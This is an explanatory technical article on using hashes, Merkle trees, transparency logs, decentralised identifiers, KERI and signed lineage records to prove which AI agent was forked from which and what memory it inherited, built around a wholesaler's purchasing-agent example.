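# Cryptographic lineage and provenance for forked AI agents and inherited memory

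## Forks, memory handovers and the cryptography they rely on

An AI agent is a running system built around a model. It includes the software that calls the model and carries out its requests, a memory that lasts between sessions, and the keys and permissions the system acts with. Most of this is files, so anyone with access to them can start a second agent in seconds, and a plain copy carries no proof of where it came from. Cryptographic lineage is meant to supply that proof through signed statements about which agent descends from which and fingerprints of the data that passed between them. The cryptography is old and well understood, but its use for agents is new. Most of the proposals date from 2025 and 2026, and they are preprints, drafts by individual engineers and small prototypes rather than adopted standards.

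Suppose agent A does the purchasing for a wholesaler. The wholesaler is A's operator, meaning that it runs A and controls A's keys. It copies A's code, settings and memory and starts the copy as agent B, to buy for a new branch. This is a fork, because A keeps running and the two develop separately from then on. Some months later, A passes the part of its memory that holds notes on deliveries to agent C, which a haulage company operates. This is a memory handover, because C receives data from A without being a copy of A. A successor is any agent that receives code, memory or authority from an earlier one, so B and C are both successors of A.

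A supplier that gets an order from B needs to know who made B, since it could be the wholesaler or somebody who found an old backup. The haulage company needs to know what C received and whether it matches what A sent. B's memory raises the same questions, because a fork may copy all of A's memory or none of it.

### What there is to copy

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026), a preprint with a working prototype, divides an agent into what must carry over for it to remain the same agent and what its operator can replace. The lasting part is P = (I, M, B), where I is the identity record (the agent's designation, relationships and values), M is the durable memory and unfinished work, and B is the "body" (the versioned code, prompts, tools, policies and tests). The replaceable part is E = (R, H, D), where R is the reasoner, usually a language model; H is the harness,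 which feeds the model and runs its tool calls; and D is the host machine. The operator can also replace chat accounts and other channels, which form a separate group.

I, M and B are files, so the operator can copy them exactly. The operator can copy the model only if they hold its weights. If the agent calls a hosted model, the copy calls the same service.

Other things an agent keeps are harder to copy cleanly. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts task ledgers, permissions, credentials, provenance records and outside commitments as part of an agent's lasting state, alongside memory. After a fork, an unpaid order in A's ledger also appears in B's, although the supplier expects one payment. A permission stored in the supplier's own database is not copied. If B starts with A's private key, nobody outside can tell B's signatures from A's,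 and Zhao and Zhao leave that case outside their guarantees. A detached copy with working credentials can keep acting until the services that accept those credentials refuse it or somebody revokes them.

Designers also disagree about how much a fork should copy, so knowing only that B is a fork of A is not enough to tell what B received. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, lists the options as the weights alone, the weights with the system prompts, or the agent's entire conversation so far, and raises the question of which copy would then count as the original. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's agent runtime, where a fork inherits the source's persona files and the transcript up to a chosen point, with permissions no wider than the source's. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes nearly the reverse, in which the descendant gets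 the software body but starts with fresh private state, without the parent's memories or credentials.

### Six events that are easy to confuse

| Event | What happens | Who is running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | A's process stops and starts again in the same environment | A |
| Migration | A's model, harness, host or chat channel changes; identity, memory and code carry over | A |
| Rollback | Some of A's state returns to an earlier version | A |
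| Replacement | A stops for good and another agent takes over its work | A successor |
| Fork | A second agent starts from a copy of A and develops separately | A and B |
| Memory handover | Some or all of A's memory goes to another agent | A and C |

Restart, migration and fork come from the lifecycle table in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, which also covers resuming a session, changing the code, updating the identity record and replicating an agent. The table has no row for rollback, replacement or memory handover.

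Migration is the operation an outsider could most easily mistake for a fork, because the files exist in two places for a while. Unlike in a fork, the old copy has to stop. In Zhao and Zhao's protocol, the source first stops taking work and a counter called the authority epoch goes up, so any service that enforces the counter rejects requests made under the old number. The operator then takes a checkpoint, verifies its hashes and versions, connects the target to its new model and accounts, and loads the state. After final checks, the target resumes the old tasks.

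Enoch's developers tested moving the open-source agent between machines, runtimes and messaging platforms. One established instance moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then switched from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity and memory hashes, its code revision and 22 historical task identifiers. In a separate supervised series, seven agents moved from Codex to another runtime, Muse, and back, and all fourteen exported copies refused to run afterwards. This is decent evidence that the fence works for copies that cooperate, but no trial involved a detached copy that ignored it.

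Without the fence, the same checkpoint runs twice, which they call replication. If somebody copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier, so the identifier cannot show which one is A. Their table distinguishes this from a fork, which creates an independently governed agent with a new identity and its own private state. The two cases can start out almost identical on disk. B is a fork rather than a second A because the wholesaler decided it would be, and outsiders learn of that decision only if somebody records it in a form they can check.

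Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, propose that every copied or forked agent get its own identifier, with the link to its parent as part of its identity. The framework uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), names that resolve to public keys without a central registry. An agent's behaviour is poor evidence of its ancestry because it can change over time. *Agent Identity Fork* (2026), a preprint from the vendor ClawSouls, describes how copies of one persona drift apart in memories and preferences as each gathers its own history. A fork may resemble its parent closely in the first week and much less after a year, though its ancestry is the same.

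He and Yu (2026) warn in *Beyond Memory* that a system which treats copying state, transferring the right to write and restoring old content all as "load checkpoint" can create a second branch unnoticed or revive a withdrawn credential. In their design, a rollback restores the old content as a new state whose parent is the current one, and leaves current permissions and revocations in place. L3M's rewind similarly adds a marker to the agent's log and restores the files it changed. Neither method can undo an order that has already been sent. He and Yu checked their rules in a Python model that reached 2,808,230 states without a violation. This tests the logic but does not show how a real database would behave in a crash.

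In He and Yu's scheme, "parent" means the previous state of the same branch. A new branch therefore has no parent, and the agent it came from may appear only as a note of provenance. The rest of the example uses "parent" in the usual sense, so A is B's parent.

When an operator retires an agent in L3M, the runtime deletes the agent's permissions but keeps its log, so nothing can run as that agent again. A replacement might then receive all of the log or none of it. When A hands its memory to C, A loses nothing, and C keeps its own code, identity and operator.

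### What an unsigned folder proves

Suppose the haulage company receives a folder labelled as A's memory, full of dated notes, with a file that names the wholesaler as the source. The company can conclude nothing about the folder's origin from these details. Anyone can type a name, set a date or edit a note, and a forger with a copy of the real notes can produce exactly the folder that the wholesaler would have sent. If the notes contain facts that only the wholesaler should know, and the company has another way to check them, it may infer that the wholesaler's data got out. It still cannot tell whether the wholesaler handed the data over or someone stole it.

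Questioning the agent does not help much either, because an unauthorised copy may answer identity questions correctly, as Zhao and Zhao point out. Even a careful design can leave this gap. Their earlier prototype, *Code Is the Body*, stores the exact version of the parent's code in each descendant's records, but they concede that its lineage records are not tamper-evident.

### Hashes and signatures

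A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, turns an input of practically any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so for practical purposes the hash identifies the input.

But computing a hash requires no secret. A forger who edits the folder can recompute every hash inside it, so hashes help only a recipient who got the right value by some other route. Hashes also hide less than people tend to assume. If a note reads "Lund delivers on" followed by a weekday, anyone who knows that format can recover the note from its hash in at most seven guesses. Hashes establish integrity, as He and Yu note, but not confidentiality, truth or the legitimacy of a policy.

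A digital signature adds the missing secret, which is the wholesaler's private key. The wholesaler publishes the matching public key and signs a statement giving the hash of A's delivery notes of 1 June. The haulage company hashes the notes it received, compares the result with the hash in the statement, and checks the signature with the public key. If a single character in the notes or the statement has been altered, one of the checks fails.

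If both pass, somebody who controlled that private key signed exactly that statement. This doesn't establish whose key it was or whether the notes are true. Someone can also sign a statement about an event that never happened. He and Yu address this by grading their system's receipts. At the lowest level, a receipt is well formed and has a valid signature. At the second, the holder of a trusted key vouches for the outcome. At the third, an auditor can rerun the decision from retained inputs, and at the highest, a proof shows that the outcome is in durable storage. They separate the levels because a system may sign a receipt a moment before its database transaction fails. The wholesaler could likewise sign a statement that it forked A into B and then never start B.

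### Why the same data must give the same bytes

Hashes and signatures work on bytes, but programs exchange data in formats that allow the same data to be written in several ways. In JSON, the text format most of these systems use, `{"child":"B","parent":"A"}` and `{"parent": "A", "child": "B"}` carry the same information but have different bytes, and so different hashes. A record that nobody had tampered with would therefore fail its check if a program read it and saved it again with different formatting.

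Canonical serialisation removes the choice. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), an informational specification, sets rules for JSON: drop the whitespace between elements, sort the property names, write each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encode the result as UTF-8. Lists keep their order. The signer and verifier both apply the rules before hashing, so both spellings above become the first one. The other common approach, used by the JSON Web Signature standard, is to wrap the original bytes in a simple fixed encoding and sign the result.

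RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every large integer. Two memory records numbered 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would end up with the same number and, if they were otherwise identical, the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such long numbers as text. RFC 8785 also leaves text unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent look identical on screen but hash differently.

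### A Merkle tree with four notes

Signing one hash of the whole folder has a drawback: to check a single note, the recipient needs all the others. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which each upper node is the hash of the two below it, avoids this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, an experimental specification from 2021 for public logs of web certificates, give exact rules. Applied to four of A's notes, m1 to m4, they produce this tree:

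```
          root
         /    \
      H12      H34
      /  \     /  \
    H1   H2  H3   H4
    |    |   |    |
    m1   m2  m3   m4

H1   = HASH(0x00 || m1)        (H2, H3 and H4 likewise)
H12  = HASH(0x01 || H1  || H2)
H34  = HASH(0x01 || H3  || H4)
root = HASH(0x01 || H12 || H34)
```

The double bar means "joined to". The wholesaler signs only the root. Suppose A gives C the note m1 and keeps the other three back. The proof that m1 belongs to the signed set is two hashes, H2 and H34. C's operator computes H1 from the note, joins it to H2 and hashes to get H12, then joins that to H34 and hashes again. If the result equals the signed root, m1 was one of the four. For m3 the proof would be H4 and H12. A forged m1 would give a different H1, and therefore a different H12 and root, unless the forger could break the hash function.

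Without the leading bytes 0x00 and 0x01, somebody could present H1 and H2 joined together as a single note, and the root would still match.

Proofs stay short as the set grows, so a proof for 1,048,576 notes is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The proof shows only that a note is in the set. C's operator cannot tell from it what m2, m3 and m4 contain, or whether one of them corrects m1. But the proof reveals H2, so C could discover m2 by guessing if m2 is short and predictable.

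### Transparency logs

Even with signed roots, the wholesaler could sign one history of A today and a different one next year, then show each outsider whichever version suits it. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public, append-only record built as a Merkle tree over all its entries, and its operator regularly publishes a signed checkpoint containing the tree's current root.

Suppose that the tree above is such a log, with lineage records in place of notes, and that the supplier saved the root when the log had four entries. It now has seven. To show that the first four are unchanged, the log operator sends one hash covering entries five to seven. The supplier joins its saved root to that hash, hashes the pair with the 0x01 prefix, and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or dropped one of the first four entries, it could not produce a hash that made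 the two match. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof. For a log of n entries, it needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

Web certificates are the established use. The logs let a domain's owner discover a bad certificate, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes building the logging into the certificate itself. RFC 9162 covers only certificates, although according to its introduction the mechanism would suit any binary data, given some rule about what the log accepts. For agents, the entry might be a signed statement that B descends from A. Once an outsider holds a checkpoint that covers the entry, the wholesaler cannot delete or reword it without detection. The log does not prevent or identify false entries by itself, so the wholesaler would have to watch for records that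 name A as a parent without its consent.

A dishonest log operator can still cheat in one way, by keeping two versions of the log, showing one to the supplier and the other to the haulage company, and giving both valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedies outside their specification. The supplier and the haulage company could catch the operator by comparing checkpoints, if they know of each other and bother to do it.

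## Identifiers for parents and successors

To check a signature from A, the supplier needs A's public key and some assurance that the key belongs to A. Resolving, or looking up, A's decentralised identifier (DID) returns a DID document, a small file that lists A's public keys and often the addresses at which others can reach A. DIDs are an adopted standard, which is unusual in this field. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made version 1.0 a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, in July 2022 and has since worked on version 1.1.

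### A DID document for agent A

Suppose the wholesaler names its agent `did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:a`. The second part, `web`, is the method, which tells software how to find the document. With this method, software fetches it from the wholesaler's own website. In shortened form, the document might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:a",
  "verificationMethod": [{
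    "id": "did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:a#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:a",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk..."
  }],
  "authentication": ["did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:a#key-1"]
}
```

The long entry gives A's public key, and the last line allows A to use that key to prove that it controls the name.

Resolving the DID only fetches this file, which anyone can do. To find out whether the agent on the other end of a connection controls the key, the supplier sends it a fresh random number and checks the agent's signature on that number against the public key in the file. The number has to be fresh, or an impostor could replay a signature that A made earlier. A valid signature shows that the agent can use the matching private key. The supplier is also trusting the wholesaler's website, because anyone who gains control of the site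 can replace the key in the file.

### What the check leaves open

A valid signature does not show which model produced the message. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid DID, builds up a good reputation and then swaps in a malicious model. The DID still works because the key has not changed. The zero-trust framework by Huang and colleagues puts a hash of the model in the DID document, but Ramil and colleagues object that the hash is only a claim that an outside issuer vouches for. An attacker who compromises the issuer can get the new model certified too. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing the agent's behaviour at runtime with what its declared model should do. This might catch a crude swap, but an agent's behaviour also drifts when its model has not been swapped.

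The DID doesn't establish who the operator is either. In the example, the domain name points to the wholesaler, but other DID methods let anyone generate a DID on a laptop with no name attached. The operator's name would have to come from a verifiable credential, which is a signed claim about the holder of a DID, and the supplier would have to trust its issuer.

Finally, a DID doesn't show that only one agent uses it. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register DIDs and fork models at negligible cost, so one operator could run a thousand agents under a thousand names. A thousand copies could also share one name. Ramil and colleagues argue that agents need identifiers computed from a key, because operators fork and retire agents at machine speed across platforms with no common registrar. Such an identifier gives each name a unique key but doesn't limit how many agents hold that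 key.

### Copied keys, new keys and forks

If the wholesaler copies A's private key to B along with everything else, the supplier's check passes for both agents. With Ed25519, a common signature scheme, A and B produce identical signatures when they sign the same message. The supplier might notice two contradictory orders, but it couldn't tell from the signatures which agent sent which order.

Suppose instead that B gets its own key and DID. The supplier can now tell A and B apart, but B's DID document looks like any new agent's, and its key has no visible relation to A's. Somebody has to sign a lineage record that links B to A.

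Operators also give existing agents new keys, for example when a key may have leaked or an employee who had access to it has left. In such a rotation, A keeps its name and gets a new key, and the old key is no longer valid. In a fork, A's key stays valid and B gets its own name and key. If an order from "the wholesaler's purchasing agent" arrives with an unfamiliar key, the supplier has to find out whether A has rotated its key, the wholesaler has forked A, or an impostor has sent the order.

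With the `web` method, the wholesaler rotates a key by editing the file on its website. Nothing in the new file proves that the holder of the old key agreed to the change. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* identifies the same problem with website certificates, because when a site changes its key, a certificate authority issues a new certificate with no cryptographic link between the new key and the old one.

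### Names computed from keys

A self-certifying identifier removes the need to get the key from a website. In its simplest form, the identifier is the public key itself or a value computed from it. Anyone who receives the identifier, the key and a signed message can check that all three belong together, without asking a registry. The drawback is that changing the key changes the identifier. If someone steals A's private key, A has to abandon the identifier and any reputation attached to it.

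KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure) keeps the name fixed while the keys change. Trust over IP, an industry group that writes specifications for digital identity, maintains it as a general protocol rather than one for AI agents. The specification is now at version 1.1. Its central object is the key event log, a chain of signed entries that records every change of key for one identifier. A's log might begin like this:

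```
0  inception    key: K0    next: hash(K1)                      signed with K0
1  interaction  seal: hash of A's delivery notes, prev: hash(0)    signed with K0
2  rotation     key: K1    next: hash(K2)         prev: hash(1)    signed with K1
```

Entry 0, the inception event, creates the identifier. It lists the first public key, K0, and a hash of the next one, K1, which the wholesaler has generated but not shown to anyone. In the usual form, A's identifier is a hash of this whole event, so altering either value would change the identifier. An event can also list several keys with a threshold, such as any two of three.

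Entry 1 contains a seal, which is a hash of outside data, and changes no keys. By signing the event, the wholesaler commits to A's delivery notes without publishing them. The seal can also be the root of a Merkle tree.

Entry 2 rotates the key. It reveals K1, which must match the hash in entry 0, and commits to the next key, K2. The wholesaler signs the entry with K1's private key. From then on, K0 has no authority over new events. A verifier reads the log from the start, checking each hash and signature, to find the current key for the same identifier.

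The advance commitment limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Somebody who steals K0 while it is current can sign messages as A, but can't rotate the identifier to a key of their own, because only K1 matches the published hash. The wholesaler can recover by rotating to K1. Trust over IP warns that theft of K1 before its first use is much worse. The thief can then publish a rotation first, and the wholesaler may lose the identifier for good. The wholesaler should therefore keep K1 somewhere A's running process can't reach.

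KERI supports this through custodial rotation, in which one party holds the keys for everyday signing and only the owner holds the keys for rotation. In the example, A's process would hold K0 and the wholesaler would keep K1 offline. When the wholesaler rotates, the event lists K1 with a signing weight of zero, alongside a new everyday key for A. K1 authorises the change and then drops out of use. A fork that copied everything in A's process would have only the everyday key, and the wholesaler could cut it off at the next rotation. Until then, the fork's signatures would still pass as A's.

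If the fork also has the rotation key, A and B can each write their own entry 3 with valid signatures. The KERI specification treats two such versions as proof of duplicity, meaning that either someone compromised the keys or their owner signed two histories. It states that an observer may be unable to tell which happened. A verifier must then stop relying on the identifier until somebody resolves the conflict.

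Verifiers still have to see both versions of a log to notice that they conflict. KERI therefore lets the owner of an identifier appoint witnesses, which sign receipts for new events. Each verifier can also choose its own watchers, which keep the first version they see and reject any later one. Somebody who gets the old key K0 after the rotation could write a false entry 1, but it would fool only a verifier whose sources had never seen the real one. Witnesses and watchers can't detect two copies of an agent that use the current key only for ordinary orders, because the orders don't appear in the log.

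### B as a delegated identifier

In KERI, one identifier can approve another, and each side has to take part. If A is to be the delegator of B, this happens in three steps:

1. B's operator generates B's own keys and writes an inception event for B. The event names A's identifier as the delegator, and the operator signs it with B's first key. B's identifier is a hash of this event, so naming a different delegator would give a different identifier.
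2. The wholesaler adds an event to A's log, signed with A's current key. This event contains a seal with B's identifier, the number of B's inception event and its hash.
3. The supplier reads both logs. If A's log has no matching seal, the supplier must reject B's inception event.

B therefore can't claim A as its delegator without A's approval. A also can't make B its delegate by sealing an event that names a different delegator or none.

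Every later rotation of B's keys needs the same pair of signatures. A thief who steals all of B's keys, including the next one, can't rotate B without a seal from A, and a thief who has only A's signing keys can't rotate B without B's next key. But this makes B depend on A. If the wholesaler abandons A's identifier, nobody can seal B's next rotation, which is awkward for a fork that is supposed to develop separately.

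Delegation also does not show that B is a fork. Trust over IP lists spreading signing work across more machines as a common use of delegation, and KERI has an option under which verifiers should treat a delegate as equivalent to its delegator. The wholesaler would have to leave this option off for B, or the supplier might treat B's orders as A's. The wholesaler could also create its own identifier and use it to approve both agents. B would then no longer depend on A, but the logs would show only that they share a delegator, not that one came from the other.

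### Weights computed from the key

KERI connects a name to its keys and to other names, but it does not connect a key to the software that uses it, so the swapped-model attack still works. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, an August 2026 preprint with working code, Suzuki tries to close this gap by computing a neural network's weights from the agent's secret key. The agent uses Solana's public test blockchain, whose coins have no monetary value.

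Registration goes as follows, where sk is the secret key and pk the public key:

```
W  = HKDF(sk, tag)      the network's weights
WC = keccak(W)          the published commitment to them
```

HKDF is a standard procedure that stretches a secret into as much random-looking data as a program needs, and keccak is a hash function. The tag is a fixed label. The operator publishes pk and WC with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both come from the same sk without revealing sk.

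At each later step, the network takes its previous internal state h(t−1) and an input x(t), and computes a new state h(t) and an action y(t). The operator proves four statements about the step:

```
WC            = keccak(W)
c(t−1)        = keccak(h(t−1))
(h(t), y(t))  = step(h(t−1), x(t), W)
c(t)          = keccak(h(t))
```

The program on the blockchain verifies the proof and checks that WC is the value from registration and that c(t−1) is the latest state on record. It also requires a signature from the agent's key on the step number and the new c(t). If all the checks pass, c(t) becomes the latest state. The step proofs don't repeat the derivation from sk, since the registration proof established it for the same WC.

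The signature alone would be enough against an outsider who lacks the key. The check on the weights is needed because the operator has the key and could otherwise run a different network under the same name.

Suzuki ran one agent for 166 steps over 2.36 days. The host program restarted twice and resumed from the state on the blockchain both times, and the blockchain rejected no steps. In a separate timing run on a single consumer graphics card, a proof took 38.7 seconds on average. Verifying each proof used about 247,000 of the 1.4 million compute units that Solana allows per transaction. Suzuki also scripted attacks on the program, which rejected substituted weights, signatures from the wrong key and replays of old proofs. The developer ran these attacks while holding the real keys, so the tests show that the deployed checks work as designed, but the claim that an outsider can't forge a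 step depends on the cryptography.

Another experiment compared the internal states of two agents with different keys. Over 20 steps, the average distance between them was 0.68, above the minimum of 0.1 that Suzuki had set. A control agent with the same key and inputs stayed at a distance of exactly zero. So if the forked agent B has a copied key, it also has a copied network, and the design can't distinguish the copy from the original.

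The blockchain forces copies of an agent to share one history. When Suzuki submitted two transactions for the same step, the first succeeded and the second failed. With two copies of the agent, whichever submitted first would decide the next state. However, the key holder can register the key again under another program or on another blockchain, which would start a second history. An outsider could see that both registrations have the same public key, but the protocol has no rule for deciding which is the original.

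The network is also tiny, with 416 weights, and untrained. Its weights are random numbers derived from the key, and the registration proof fails for any others. An extension lets the agent switch to new weights, but these are also derived from the key rather than learned. The method therefore can't be used for A, which relies on a trained language model. Size would also be a problem, since Suzuki expects the work needed for a proof to grow roughly in proportion to the computation in each step. For agents built on language models, the paper suggests signing a running record of prompts and memory entries instead, but leaves the design to later work.

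Even for the small network, outsiders have to trust the host in several ways. The secret key is stored unencrypted on one computer, and anyone who copies it can act as the agent. The operator can stop the agent at any time by no longer producing proofs. In the basic version the operator also chooses the inputs, so a valid step can rest on invented data. A later version accepts only inputs signed with a registered key, but in Suzuki's runs the operator held that key too. Keys can't be rotated as they can in KERI, so the only remedy after a leak is to abandon the identity and register a new one.

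### Deriving B's key from A's

Suzuki also proposes a way for an agent to have children, which the prototype does not implement. The child's key would come from the parent's:

```
sk_B = HKDF(sk_A, tag_child)
```

This is attractive because descent becomes a mathematical relationship between the keys rather than a database entry. Outsiders couldn't see that relationship directly, because they have only the two public keys, which look unrelated. To show it, the operator would presumably have to publish another zero-knowledge proof, similar to the one at registration.

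But whoever holds sk_A can run this formula again to get sk_B, the key that B uses. The parent can therefore sign as the child, and its signatures will pass the check against B's public key. If the wholesaler sells the new branch, with B, to a competitor, the wholesaler still has sk_A and can place orders in B's name. The supplier can't distinguish these orders from B's own, so if the competitor disowns an order, the supplier can't tell whether B placed it.

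Somebody who steals A's key can also derive B's key and the keys of any forks that B has derived in the same way. Neither B nor someone who steals B's key can work back to sk_A, because HKDF is one-way. Suzuki acknowledges part of the problem in discussing recovery, noting that moving to a derived key after a leak does not help because the thief can derive it too.

Suzuki compares the use of HKDF to cryptocurrency wallets that generate many keys from one master secret. This is convenient for a wallet, because one person owns all the keys and wants to be able to restore them. It suits a fork much less well if B must answer for its own actions. KERI's delegation avoids this problem. B's keys can be independent random values and A only seals a hash of B's event, so A can't produce B's signature, though it can refuse to approve B's next rotation.

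### Hardware attestation

Some processors offer another way to tie a key to running software. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called an enclave, and signs a statement containing a hash of the program's code, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program can generate its own key pair inside the enclave and have the processor include the public key in the statement. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can then verify that this public key belongs to a program with that hash.

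This works for ordinary software and needs no 39-second proof at each step. If the operator runs the model inside the enclave, the program can also hash the trained weights. If A calls a hosted model, the enclave on A's side can attest only to the software that makes the call. Ramil and colleagues point out a related limit in SPIFFE, a standard that gives identities to cloud software. It identifies the running machine or container but not the weights.

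Using enclaves requires trusting the hardware. Researchers have broken enclaves before, and Suzuki lists such attacks as the weak point of Spore.fun, a project that runs self-funding agents in them. But enclaves can protect a key from the operator, which Suzuki's design cannot do alone. Suzuki cites an agent called tee_hee_he, whose enclave kept its account and wallet keys even from its developers while it ran. Suzuki suggests combining the two approaches by keeping sk inside an enclave.

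If A's key never leaves the enclave, copying A's files does not copy the key, so B has to start with a new one. But two enclaves that run the same code report the same hash, so the attestation would look the same whether B was a fork of A or a fresh installation of the same software.

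## Signed lineage records and who created the successor

The lineage record that links B to A is a short signed statement that names the two agents and the event that connects them. Designs differ in their details, but a minimal record of B's fork might look like this:

```
{
  "event": "fork",
  "parent": "did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:a",
  "child": "did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:b",
  "time": "2026-06-01T09:00:00Z",
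  "startState": "sha256:7b1e...",
  "previous": "sha256:c04f...",
  "signatures": {"parent": "...", "child": "..."}
}
```

Each signature covers the canonical form of everything in the record except the signatures. `startState` is a hash of the files that B started from, or the root of a Merkle tree over them.

The record needs an event type because a fork isn't the only event that links an old key to a new one. IETF's *TrustChain Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force), uses "succession" to mean an agreement between an old and a new key pair that carries one identity forward. This is a key rotation, which creates no second agent. The record also needs a fixed time format, since 09:00 UTC and 10:00 in a zone one hour ahead are the same moment written as different bytes. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), another draft, has verifiers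 reject any time that is not in UTC with a final Z.

The `previous` field contains the hash of the record that introduced A. If B later becomes a parent, its child's record will contain the hash of this one, so the supplier can follow the links back to the first agent. The link also stops A's operator from later substituting a different record for A, because the new record's hash would not match. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, point out that without such links, somebody can remove a record from the middle of a chain and the signatures on all the others still verify. They add a signed count of ancestors so that a verifier notices when somebody presents only part of the chain. *PEDIGREE*, an IETF draft on delegation between agents, has the verifier recheck the parent's own token to catch someone who swaps in a different parent.

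### One signature or two

| Who signs | False claims that still pass |
|---|---|
| A only | A claims an unrelated agent as its successor, or one that never ran |
| B only | B claims any parent whose record is public |
| A and B | The two key holders agree on a fork that never happened, or on the wrong starting state |

The gap in the first row could matter if royalties one day follow verifiable ancestry, as Suzuki suggests they could. Anyone could then profit by claiming a successful agent as their child, whereas few people would otherwise want to adopt a stranger's agent. The second row is the more pressing danger for the supplier, because an impostor wants to benefit from A's reputation.

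Liu and Yu study companies whose agents delegate tasks to one another, but the link between parent and child has the same form as in a fork. In their simplest design, each record contains the hash of the parent's record, and only the child's operator signs. A second design replaces that hash with a Merkle root over all the ancestors. In the third, the parent's operator must also sign a text containing the hash of the parent's record and every field of the child's record.

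They then suppose that an attacker has stolen the child's key and wants to attach the child to a parent of the attacker's choice. The attacker always succeeds against the two designs with one signature, because anyone can compute the hash of a public record. The Merkle tree doesn't prevent this, since it only hashes the same ancestors differently and nobody else has to agree. The attacker would have to forge the parent's signature to defeat the design with two signatures.

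As expected, the program rejected all 27,000 altered records in a fixed set of tests, which Liu and Yu treat as a check that the code enforces its rules and not as a measure of security. They also ran 30 tasks through a small chain of real services with a language model. A task took 813 milliseconds on average with two signatures and 771 with no evidence. A bigger drawback than the delay is that the parent's signer has to be online, because the delegation fails if the signer refuses or doesn't answer. That could be a problem for agents that delegate often, but it hardly matters for a fork, which an operator makes once.

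The second signature adds much less when one company holds both keys. The wholesaler runs A and B, so it can sign for either. No design here protects against an attacker who has both keys. Liu and Yu ask for only one signature between agents of the same operator. If the new branch were a separate company with its own keys, the record would show that two parties had agreed.

### From a valid signature to "A created B"

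Suppose that both signatures on B's record verify. To conclude that A created B, the supplier needs at least four premises:

1. The key behind the parent's signature belonged to A.
2. A controlled that key at the time of signing.
3. The record describes the system that now runs as B.
4. No conflicting record exists.

Anybody can generate a key and write A's name next to it, so the supplier has to get A's key from somewhere other than the record. Programmers break this rule easily. IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), an Internet-Draft on public logs for agents, reports that two outsiders reviewed its reference verifier and, within a day, each found a different case in which the program checked a signature with a key from the file it was testing. A forger could have made up a history, signed it with a new key and included that key in the file. The developers then found the same fault in their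 own instructions for running the program.

Control of the key is harder to establish, partly because the signer supplies the timestamp. A thief who steals A's key in September can sign a record and date it 1 June. The supplier therefore needs a time from somebody else, such as the operator of a public log. If the wholesaler also revokes the key in that log, everyone can see which records were logged before the revocation. This doesn't help with records that the thief logs between the theft and the revocation. According to the IETF draft, operators can shorten this period but can't eliminate it.

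The signature is the act of whoever holds the key, which may not be A. If the wholesaler's staff or a hosting company signs on A's behalf, A's process may never have touched the key, and the signer may never have looked at A's memory.

The link between the record and the running system is weaker still. The `startState` hash covers only what B began with, and B's memory starts to change on its first day. The supplier also can't compute the hash from outside. A challenge to B shows only that the system that responds can use B's key, and attested hardware gives further assurance only to those who trust its manufacturer. Liu and Yu make a more modest proposal, in which a program separate from the agent and controlled by the operator signs a hash of every output it releases. If the program can be trusted, the supplier could use this receipt to show that B's operator released a particular order,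 but not that the fork described in the record wrote it.

A signed record cannot prove that no conflicting record exists. The holder of A's key might sign a second record that gives B a different starting state, or another agent might also claim B as its child. If everyone agrees to ignore records outside a public log, the supplier can check all the entries for A and B for conflicts. Otherwise, it can say only that it found none where it looked.

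Even if all four premises hold, a signed fork record doesn't prove that anyone copied an agent. The wholesaler's engineers could write B from scratch and sign a fork record with A's key. The signatures show only that the holder of A's key declared B a successor and that the holder of B's key accepted. This is a weaker claim than "A created B", but it may be enough for the supplier, who may only want to know whether the wholesaler acknowledges B.

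### Parent-signed certificates for self-replicating agents

In *Proof-of-Descendancy*, a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ahmed (2026) builds a lineage scheme for agents that copy themselves. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants. The scheme addresses the threat of an agent that holds a valid key but is spoofed, cloned or otherwise unauthorised, since owning a key doesn't show that an agent descends, with permission, from a trusted origin.

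In Ahmed's framework, the parent signs a certificate for each child, and a chain of certificates leads back to the trusted origin. The framework collects certificates in a Merkle tree and anchors the tree in Bitcoin. Before an agent joins the network, the framework also checks whether the agent's certificate has been revoked and what the agent may do. It generates keys with a hierarchical deterministic scheme, as cryptocurrency wallets do. If a child's key is derived from its parent's secret, the framework has the same weakness as Suzuki's derived keys.

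Anchoring a root in a Bitcoin block lets anyone check that the certificates under it existed by the time of that block, so a thief can't make a certificate in September and pass it off as one from a June block. But anyone who pays the fee can also put the hash of a false certificate on Bitcoin. Ahmed therefore treats the parent's signature as the evidence of authorisation, and the anchor only as evidence that nobody has altered the certificate since.

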